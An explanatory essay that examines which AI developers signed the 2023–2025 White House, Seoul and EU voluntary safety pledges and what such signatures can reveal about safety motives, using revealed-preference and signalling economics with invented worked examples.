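# What AI developers' decisions to sign voluntary safety pledges can and cannot reveal

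## Which safety pledges were AI developers offered from 2023 to 2025, and who signed them?

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a company's published promise, not required by law, to follow stated safety practices. Between 2023 and 2025, governments offered three such pledges to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The White House announced the first in July 2023. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the second, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union published the third, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025. Each has a public list of signatories, and seven companies appear on all three: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

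*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions other pledges from these years: a G7 code of conduct, a Canadian code for generative AI and a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse. The three main pledges are best suited to comparison because most of the large Western developers appear in more than one of them.

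All three pledges deal, wholly or in part, with frontier AI models, which are roughly the models at or near the best capability available at the time. The Seoul text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines them more fully as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that handle many kinds of task, as the language models behind chatbots do, and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative, the bar rises whenever a stronger model is released. A company that trails the leaders can therefore sign a frontier pledge that, for now, covers few or none of its models.

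### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That day's fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presents their pledge as a step toward an executive order and legislation.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop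 ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, and prioritise research on harms to society. The eighth commitment was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which a company might well have already considered part of its business.

The pledge had no deadline. The companies adopted it immediately and said they intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism, but adds that a company that broke its public promise could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for deceptive business practices.

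One clause limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded every model then on the market. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as markers of that frontier.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several were better known for selling software, chips or data services than for building models to rival GPT-4, and the July clause might never have covered any of their models. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had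 produced. The September text is looser elsewhere. It allows that companies' responsibilities differ by role, and it asks for attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Apple was the last to sign, a year after the first group, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported its signature on 26 July 2024. Wang and colleagues say Apple signed after it launched Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. They also point out that the next administration did not undo the companies' commitments when it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

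### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named sixteen companies that had agreed to the second pledge. They included all seven companies from the first White House group, and Cohere and IBM from the second. The new signatories were xAI, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

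Each signatory made a new promise, to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. A framework sets out the severe risks the company tests for, the level of risk it would find intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Some companies already had frameworks, and the UK government's press release allowed for this ("where they have not done so already"). In the same release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, pointed to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had adopted the year before.

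The text behind the framework is more demanding than the White House one. Signatories agree to assess risks before they deploy a frontier model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds clear enough for someone to check whether a model has crossed them, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, a company may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

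The Seoul text also restates the eight White House commitments, almost topic for topic, as current best practice. Companies such as xAI and Mistral, which never signed the White House commitments, therefore took on much the same practices in Seoul.

Four companies joined later. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit and the deadline for the frameworks. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

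### The EU Code of Practice

Unlike the other two, the EU's Code is tied to a binding law, the EU AI Act. The Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in Europe, and heavier duties on the few whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they are complying with the Act.

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, the copyright chapter helps companies put in place the policy that the Act requires, and the safety and security chapter concerns only the makers of the most advanced models. Companies may leave out a chapter, but must then prove in some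 other way that they meet the duties it covers.

There was no formal deadline for signing the Code, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for these models began to apply. It also said that the Commission would focus on whether signatories were keeping to the Code, and would treat those that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

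Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign and complained of legal uncertainties (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

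The European Commission's list of full signatories shrank from 28 names in April 2026 to 21 by September 2026. Eight names had gone, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one had been added. None of the eight was a large developer.

Governments have kept collecting signatures since 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the pledge as part of a self-regulatory approach. In November, ten companies signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

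### Who signed what

The table shows which of the three pledges from 2023 to 2025 each of twelve developers signed. "Signed late" means the company joined after the main rounds of signing. Nvidia's White House signature is not marked late because Nvidia was part of a second group of signers that the White House announced in September 2023.

| Developer | White House (2023) | Seoul (2024) | EU Code (2025) |
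|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Declined |
| xAI | No known invitation | Signed | Signed in part (safety and security chapter) |
| Mistral | No known invitation | Signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed (September 2023) | Signed late (February 2025) | Not on the list |
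| Apple | Signed late (July 2024) | No known invitation | Not on the list |
| Zhipu | No known invitation | Signed | Not on the list |
| DeepSeek | No known invitation | No known invitation | Not on the list |

Of the 36 cells, 25 contain a signature of some kind and one contains an open refusal. The other ten are blank and easy to misread.

A company's absence from the first two pledges does not show that it refused to sign, because governments chose whom to approach. The White House began with an even smaller group, inviting the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The seven companies that signed in July were a sensible selection. A commentator at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in CNAS (2023) that they included most of the companies with the skill and computing power to build frontier AI. But the official announcements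 name only the companies that agreed, not any that were invited and declined. The absences of Apple, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek should not be held against them. AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* reported that the reason for Apple's absence that July was unclear, and Apple signed a year later. xAI's absence is easier to explain, since Musk launched the company that same month, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek are foreign companies, and the White House later described its first fifteen signatories as "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

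On 17 July 2025, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) invited any provider of a general-purpose model to sign by submitting a form. Apple, Nvidia, Zhipu and DeepSeek could therefore have signed if they provided such a model, so their absence from the EU list is somewhat more informative than an absence from the White House list. It is still less informative than the decision of Meta, the only company to announce that it would not sign. A company may be absent because it prefers to prove compliance in its own way, which the Act permits, because it does not think the duties apply to it, or because it has not got round to signing a document that has no closing date.

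The table alone cannot show that the companies that signed care about safety or that the one that refused does not. Signing could reflect a safety motive, meaning a company's willingness to give something up to reduce the risks of its AI, apart from any commercial or legal return. But four other explanations would put the same names on the same lists. Signing may have required so little that a company with no interest in safety would have signed as well. It may have improved the company's reputation with customers, employees or officials. The company may have expected similar rules to become law and signed to prepare for them (regulatory anticipation). Or it may have signed in the hope of making binding rules weaker or less likely (pre-emption of law).

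## When is a signature evidence of a motive?

When the White House announced its first seven signatories, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar welcomed the news in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with private sector commitments will help the US strike the right balance on managing AI risks* (2023). They wrote that the leading US tech companies had "made clear their commitment to building safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", inferring what the companies wanted from the companies' actions. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference and have argued since the 1930s about how much it can support.

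### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains that he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a price change had left the consumer better off. Suppose a shopper who can afford either tea or coffee buys tea. By Samuelson's method, she has revealed that she prefers tea, and if she buys coffee next week at the same prices, her choices are inconsistent. The method was appealing because it needs no access to her mind. Samuelson hoped to get rid of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preference through choice (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* points out that, on this approach, consistency is a property of the choices themselves and involves no underlying motive.

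The revealed-preference method was designed to do without motives, so it is poorly suited to finding them. In *Private and Public Preferences*, Kuran considers someone who joins a riot against the government. His choice reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but it doesn't show that he wants a new government. He may simply have thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, a company whose rivals are all going to the White House to sign a pledge may sign because it thinks staying out is risky.

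Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) raises a related difficulty using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If both cooperate because they follow a shared code, they behave just like people who care about each other, and an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will attribute to them a concern they may not have. AI developers may face such a dilemma. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) discusses an argument by Askell and colleagues that if responsible development costs more, even well-meaning companies have reason to act less responsibly while others do. A company could therefore sign a common pledge because it wants its rivals held to the same rule, without caring much about the harm the rule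 prevents.

The philosopher Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. His central objection is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. A diner who orders fish because she wrongly thinks the steak has run out has not shown that she prefers fish. Likewise, if two companies have identical motives, one may sign a pledge and the other decline because only one expects Congress to legislate next year, or because their lawyers read the same clause differently.

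Philosophers still disagree about whether the theory can answer this objection. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must appeal to beliefs when they describe the options an agent is choosing between, but argues that they can otherwise treat preference as a matter of behaviour. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, rejects three strategies for defending the theory. The dispute matters little for safety pledges, because even on Thoma's account an observer has to describe the options as the company saw them, and "accept new duties" is a different option from "repeat in public what we already do".

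A signature shows that the company expected signing to be better for it than not signing, considering everything that affected the decision, from risk to revenue. Inferring a safety motive requires further facts.

### A condition for signing

The five explanations fit into a single condition. A company signs if

B + R + L + sS > C

Each term compares signing with not signing, as the company expected things to turn out at the time:

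- B is the direct business benefit, such as a customer that prefers to buy from signatories.
- R is the gain in reputation.
- L is the legal benefit. It includes easier compliance with a law already passed, preparation for a law on its way, and a better chance of avoiding one. L is negative if the pledge exposes the company to legal claims it would otherwise escape.
- S is the reduction in risk that the company expects to follow from its signing, and s is the weight it puts on that reduction, which measures its safety motive.
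- C is the cost of signing and then doing what the pledge requires.

A company with no safety motive (s = 0) will still sign if B + R + L exceeds C. If signing requires almost nothing of the company, C is close to zero and almost any benefit is enough. If the company signs for its reputation, R is large. Anticipating regulation and trying to pre-empt it both work through L, although they imply opposite hopes about whether a law will pass.

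If a company signs, an observer can rearrange the condition to infer that sS is greater than C − (B + R + L). Suppose, in invented units, that a pledge costs 10 and brings 2 in business, 5 in reputation and 4 in legal benefit. These benefits total 11, so the company would sign even if s were 0, and its signature is no evidence about s. Without the legal benefit, the total is only 7, so a signature would show that the company valued the safety gain at more than 3.

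This inference requires the observer to know the other terms. The test is cleanest when the observer knows that B, R and L are all negligible, because a company that signs must then value safety at more than the full cost. Knowing their exact sizes also helps, as long as their total is less than the cost. If their sizes are unknown, the observer cannot distinguish a company with a strong safety motive from one that signed for good publicity.

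Even when we know B, R, L and C, we cannot tell from a company's choice whether it cares about safety (s) or how much good it thinks the pledge will do (S). The condition contains s only in the product sS. OpenAI, for instance, already had a safety framework when it promised in Seoul to publish one. The promise may have changed little about what it did afterwards. If so, S was small, and OpenAI's signature would be weak evidence about s. Similarly, a company that refuses may be indifferent to safety, or it may care and think the pledge useless.

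Treating a company as having one motive is also a simplification. Rosenstock observes that a pledge can honestly report its drafters' intentions and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do, if nothing inside or outside the company makes it act on those intentions.

### When signing separates companies

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) explains when observers can infer a hidden quality from an action. In its example, an employer can see how much education workers have but not how productive they are. Members of one group produce 1 and members of the other produce 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Education does not make anyone more productive.

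Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's wage by 1. Less productive workers won't get that much education if y* is above 1, and more productive workers will if y*/2 is below 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly and confirms the employer's belief about education. Economists call this outcome separating, because different types act differently. If the threshold were 0.5, everyone would reach it and the employer would learn nothing, which economists call pooling. Spence's general condition is that the signal must be easier to acquire for those who have the quality than for those who lack it.

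Safety pledges can meet this condition, because a company that values the safety gain recovers part of the cost. Its net cost is C − sS, while a company with no safety motive bears the whole of C. If the two are otherwise alike, only the company with the safety motive signs when B + R + L lies between those two amounts. With a cost of 10 and a safety gain valued at 4, that range is 6 to 10. Both companies sign above 10, and neither signs below 6. Making a pledge more demanding therefore makes signatures more informative only up to a point. If a pledge demands a great deal and offers almost nothing in return, even companies that care about safety won't sign, and a refusal will reveal as little about motive as a signature on an undemanding pledge.

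Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the same to send, usually nothing, whatever the truth is. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such messages can still carry information. In their model, a sender knows some quantity and reports on it to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The sender ends up reporting only a range that contains the quantity, and the report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything when the two sides have common interests, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the messages were meaningless.

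The interests of governments and AI companies partly align. Neither wants a disaster, so a company has some reason to be truthful about, say, a dangerous ability it has found in a model. It has less reason to be truthful about its own motives, because a careless developer gains as much from a reputation for care as a careful one does. Both will therefore claim to be careful if making the claim has no downside. Rosenstock draws on similar considerations to reach the strong conclusion that declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They become signals only where the companies that make them behave in reliably different ways from those that don't.

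She adds that a signal can become less informative over time, citing Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A company that published safety commitments before anyone requested them may have revealed something about itself. Once governments, journalists and customers start to check who has signed, companies have a reason to sign that is unrelated to what signing originally indicated.

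### How rewards and publicity blur a good deed

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models what an onlooker can learn from a good deed when the person doing it may also want a reward or applause. In the model, the size of someone's contribution depends on the sum of three motives: the intrinsic wish to help, the material reward and the reputational return. The onlooker sees only the contribution and has to guess how much each motive mattered. These motives correspond closely to the terms of the signing condition: sS is the intrinsic motive, B and L are material rewards, and R is the reputational return.

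The model gives a formula for how far to trust the deed. In its simplest version, where public spirit and love of money are unrelated and everyone cares equally about their image, the onlooker should credit intrinsic motivation with a fraction ρ of any unexpected generosity, where

ρ = 1 / (1 + y²σ²ᵧ/σ²ₐ)

Here y is the rate of reward, σ²ₐ measures how much people differ in public spirit, and σ²ᵧ measures how much they differ in their appetite for the reward. With no reward, ρ is 1 and the deed is fully informative. If people differ equally in both respects, a reward of 1 cuts ρ to a half and a reward of 2 cuts it to a fifth. The reward lowers ρ because the onlooker doesn't know how much each person wanted it. If everyone had the same appetite for it, the onlooker could subtract its effect, and ρ would stay at 1 however large the reward was. Signing, unlike giving, is a yes-or-no act, so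 subtracting the effect doesn't help once the reward is large enough for everyone to sign.

Publicity has a similar effect. It strengthens the incentive to do good, but it also makes people suspect that a good deed was done for show. When people differ in how much they care about their image and publicity is already high, Bénabou and Tirole find that ρ, which measures how informative the deed is, is roughly inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of publicity. Multiplying publicity by eight therefore doubles the average person's reputational incentive but makes the deed about a quarter as informative. They note that anonymous donations are widely considered the most admirable and typically make up less than 1% of all donations. Developers cannot sign a safety pledge anonymously, since the lists of signatories are public.

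There is some experimental evidence that people anticipate this suspicion. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study in which Mellström and Johannesson (2005) asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to a cancer charity. Men's answers changed much less, and a larger share of them agreed with the payment than without it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women cared more about seeming compassionate and so had more to lose when payment made their motives less clear. The subjects were individuals, and a company with shareholders will rarely turn down a reward in order to look selfless. Still, the experiment supports the model's main assumption, that the same act signals something different when it is rewarded.

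In the model, a whole industry can also come to sign. Companies may sign to gain honour or to avoid stigma. If observers believe that only a few companies are reckless, stigma matters more, because each new signature makes observers think worse of the companies that haven't signed. Signing then becomes more attractive as more companies sign. If companies care enough about their reputations, the same group could end up with all of them signing or none, with no difference in how much they care about safety.

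### The case for reading signatures as evidence

A public promise does have consequences for those who break it, and the best argument for taking signatures seriously starts there. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, deals with how governments and companies can reveal their intentions about AI. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.) It defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. It describes four mechanisms:

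- Tying hands means committing oneself before an audience, for example by publicly promising to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a company builds large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is the report's example.

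A signature is mainly a tying-hands signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study from international relations, describes this as a signal whose sender loses something only if it reneges. The prospect of that loss can deter some companies from signing, even if they would lose nothing at the time they sign. A company that plans to sign and then ignore the pledge avoids most of C but risks being caught. If p is the chance of being caught and F the damage that would follow, its expected loss is pF. When both pF and C exceed B + R + L, a company with no safety motive gains neither by cheating nor by complying, so it doesn't sign. The companies that still sign are those for which the safety gain makes signing worthwhile.

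Some of F is real, since Davis Wright Tremaine's warning about action by the Federal Trade Commission applies to any US company that breaks a public promise, and employees or journalists may react more quickly than regulators. The weak point is p. An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company paid proper attention to self-replication in its internal tests, or looked at other dangers "where relevant". The vaguer the promise, the less it constrains the company. CSET also cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

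Giving up revenue seems to be better evidence of a motive than a signature. In an example from CSET's case study of language models, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. CSET treated the delay as an installment cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the decision lost the company its lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. A company with no safety motive would be less likely to delay a release in this way, though Amodei has an obvious interest in how people remember the decision.

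However, a company can benefit even from an expensive act. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it planned to withhold from the public because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic instead gave access to selected partners so that defenders could prepare. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. These events are consistent with Anthropic waiting until it had adequate safeguards, but also with it having found a good way to advertise. Holding back a product makes C large, but an observer still has to estimate B and R.

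### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts with even odds that a company has a safety motive. Of companies with one, 98% would sign a particular pledge that demands little of them. Of companies without one, 90% would sign it too, for their reputation or for legal reasons.

If 98 of 100 companies with a safety motive sign a pledge, and 90 of 100 companies without one also sign, the chance that a given signatory has the motive is 98 out of 188, or 52%. Signing therefore raises the probability by two percentage points, from 50%. Of the 12 companies that refuse, two have a safety motive, so a refusal lowers the probability from 50% to 17%.

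The likelihood ratio expresses the same result by dividing the probability of an observation under one explanation by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all. The ratio is 98/90, or about 1.09, for the signature and 2/10, or 0.2, for the refusal. When nearly every company signs, a refusal is much more informative than a signature, so it may deserve attention even if a signature does not.

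Additional signatures add little evidence. Even if each signature were independent evidence, signing three such pledges would raise the probability that a company is motivated by safety to only 56%. The decisions are not independent, because a company that signed the first pledge for its reputation probably signed the next one for the same reason, so the actual increase is smaller. By contrast, a single act that 60% of safety-motivated companies would take, but only 10% of others, would raise the probability to 86%.

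Pressure to sign makes a signature even weaker evidence of motive. Suppose half the companies would have signed regardless of their motives, perhaps because a government made refusing awkward. A signature then raises the probability to only 51%. A refusal still lowers it to 17%, because only companies that are free to choose refuse.

#### What legal exposure does to a refusal

The 17% figure assumes that companies without a safety motive are five times as likely to refuse to sign as companies with one. This assumption can fail if signing would create a serious legal problem for some companies, for a reason unrelated to safety. For example, a pledge might include promises about copyright that would hurt a company in a lawsuit over its training data. Such a company would refuse whether or not it had a safety motive.

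If 5% of both types are exposed in this way and the observer cannot tell which, a refusal lowers the probability to 32% instead of 17%. If 20% are exposed, it falls only to 44%, and if half are exposed, it falls only to 48%. When the observer knows that a company is exposed and that the exposure alone was enough to make it refuse, the refusal is not evidence about safety, and the probability stays at 50%.

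Bénabou and Tirole give a general formula for cases in which some people cannot contribute for reasons that onlookers cannot verify. As such excuses become more common, abstaining carries less stigma, but contributing earns the same honour. The invented numbers follow this pattern, since a signature raises the probability to 52% however many companies are exposed.

The effect can even reverse. Suppose that 20% of safety-motivated companies are exposed but only 12% of the others, because companies that mean to keep their promises read the small print more carefully. A refusal then slightly raises the probability that a company is safety-motivated, to 51%. An observer can't distinguish this case from the first one by the refusal alone, and so needs to know how the pledge would have affected the company's legal position.

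### What each explanation predicts

Signing a pledge that requires little barely changes the odds, so an observer has to look for conduct that the explanations predict differently. Signing a pledge with legal effect is a start, because legal effect changes both L and C. A company that signed earlier pledges because they required almost nothing should hesitate once the duties have legal force, while a company preparing for regulation should welcome a text that sets out how to comply.

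Meeting a pledge's deadlines takes money and staff, so it helps to separate companies that care about safety from those that signed because signing was easy. It does less to rule out reputation as the motive, since a missed deadline makes news, which a company concerned about its image would also want to avoid. Unpublicized safety work would be a better test, but outsiders cannot observe it.

A company's position on a law with the same content as the pledge is the most direct evidence of whether it signed to pre-empt regulation. A company that signed to avoid binding rules has no reason to want the pledge made law. But support does not prove a safety motive, since a company that already does what the law would require may want its rivals to bear the same costs. Opposition is ambiguous too, because a company can accept a rule and still object to the penalties or the regulator that come with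 it.

The last observation comes close to a natural experiment. If the threat of law fades after a company has signed, much of L disappears while the other terms stay roughly the same. Economists have built formal models of such threats, chiefly for environmental pledges. Companies that signed because of the threat should lose interest, while companies with a safety motive should carry on as long as that motive, together with business and reputation, still outweighs the cost. Reputation complicates this observation too, because publicly dropping a pledge may look worse than never having signed.

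The entries in the table are tendencies. Each row describes a company that signed mainly for one reason, but a real company may have had several.

| Main reason for signing | Signs a cheap pledge | Signs a pledge with legal effect | Delivers on time | Supports a law with the same content | Keeps the pledge when the legal threat fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety motive | Yes | Yes, if it thinks the duties reduce risk and the legal exposure is bearable | Yes, including work outsiders cannot see | Usually, unless it thinks the law badly designed | Yes, unless the cost becomes too high |
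| Low cost | Yes | Only if the duties add little to what it already does | The easy parts | Only if the law would cost it little | Only the parts that stay cheap |
| Reputation | Yes, especially if rivals sign | Yes, if people would notice its absence | The visible parts | In public, if the law is popular | While people are watching |
| Regulatory anticipation | Yes, if the pledge resembles the expected law | Yes, readily | Yes, in time for the law | Accepts it, and prefers a version close to its own practice | Loses interest as the law becomes less likely |
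| Pre-emption of law | Yes, preferably along with rivals | Only if it expects something stricter otherwise | Enough to suggest that no law is needed | No | Little reason to, unless the threat may return |

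## What did a signature cost, and what reputation did it buy?

Two of the rival explanations, that signing demanded little and that it helped a company's reputation, belong together because a company weighs the burden of signing against the gain in reputation. The White House commitments offer the best evidence on that balance, since several signatories published accounts in July 2023 of what they were already doing.

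### What the eight commitments added

The cost of signing a pledge includes only the additional effort it requires. If thorough testing costs $10 million and a company already spends $8 million on it, a promise to test thoroughly costs another $2 million. The table sorts the eight commitments by how much they added to what leading developers were already doing in July 2023. The sorting requires judgement because most commitments combine a familiar practice, a vague phrase and something new.

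| Commitment | Main character | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Partly existing, partly new | Most companies tested their own models, but not all had promised outside testing |
| Sharing information on risks | Loosely worded | Joining a suitable forum was enough |
| Protecting model weights | Existing practice | Weights are valuable trade secrets |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Loosely worded | The text does not specify which flaws qualify |
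| Marking AI-generated sound and images | New spending | Companies had to build marking and detection tools |
| Publishing reports on new models | Partly existing, partly new | Companies already published some of the information |
| Research on harms to society | Loosely worded | The text sets no amount and no date |
| AI for problems such as cancer | Existing practice | It was ordinary business |

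Most of the seven companies already attacked their own models in-house, as Diamond reported for CNN in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, but they had never all promised to let outside experts test systems before release. How much this would cost was unclear. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the commitment gives no detail about what the testing would involve or who would do it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an academic quoted in Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge* (2023), said that nobody knew how to do the external testing the White House wanted.

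A safety test becomes expensive when its result delays or cancels a product. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House text does not explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could report an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its word. The Seoul commitments were potentially far more expensive because they included a promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold.

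Microsoft's own list of promises shows how little signing could require of a company at first. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and it promised to refer customers of those models to whatever test results OpenAI made available (Microsoft, 2023). It also promised independent outside testers for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future".

Protecting model weights was in the companies' interest even without the pledge. In the CNAS commentary *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist observed that a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so its owner had a financial reason to guard it. The pledge also left the standard to each company, calling for protection consistent with what the company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

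The pledge left companies free to release their model weights deliberately. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", because anyone who has the weights can strip out a model's safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 only days earlier, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. A ban on publishing powerful models would have been the hardest term for Meta to accept, but the pledge contained none. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised, given how much the signatories disagreed about open release. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested more generally that the text may be vague because that was all the companies would accept.

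The promise to share information may even have saved some companies trouble. Microsoft's list, dated two days before the White House announcement, already includes a joint commitment with Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic and OpenAI to work through a forum on safety standards. The four launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement. Ee and O'Brien add that the White House's endorsement may have eased worries about antitrust limits on cooperation between rivals. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members, so for them the promise was more of a new obligation.

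If a company already ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, it could meet the promise to reward outsiders by adding its AI systems to the scheme. Google had recently expanded its own bounty in this way. A year later Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety work, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models "arguably complies" with the promise's wording.

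Marking sound and images required the most new engineering. Companies had to build watermarks or other records of origin, and tools that let people check whether an item came from their system, but some of this work was already under way. Microsoft had announced its marking system for images in May 2023 and expected to finish the engineering by the end of the year, while Google's *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* promised watermarking "soon". The pledge exempts the default voices of AI assistants and does not cover written text. Caleb Withers of CNAS considered the omission of text a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems of the time mostly worked with text.

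Slaughter and May noted that several companies already published some information about their models while withholding the rest for competitive or safety reasons. The reporting commitment lists what a report should contain, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests, but lets a company withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The research commitment is much less detailed. Companies commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and Brandie Nonnecke of Berkeley told Tech Brew that recent cuts to such teams were a reason for scepticism. For the commitment to AI that helps society, Google could already cite its work on flood forecasting and breast cancer screening.

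### How the scope and expiry clauses lowered the cost

Five of the eight commitments, on red-teaming, model weights, bug bounties, marking and published reports, apply only to models or systems "within scope". The July scope covered only models beyond the "current industry frontier", so these five applied to nothing on the day of signing. The other three, on sharing information, researching harms and building useful AI, had no such limit, but they were also among the easiest to satisfy.

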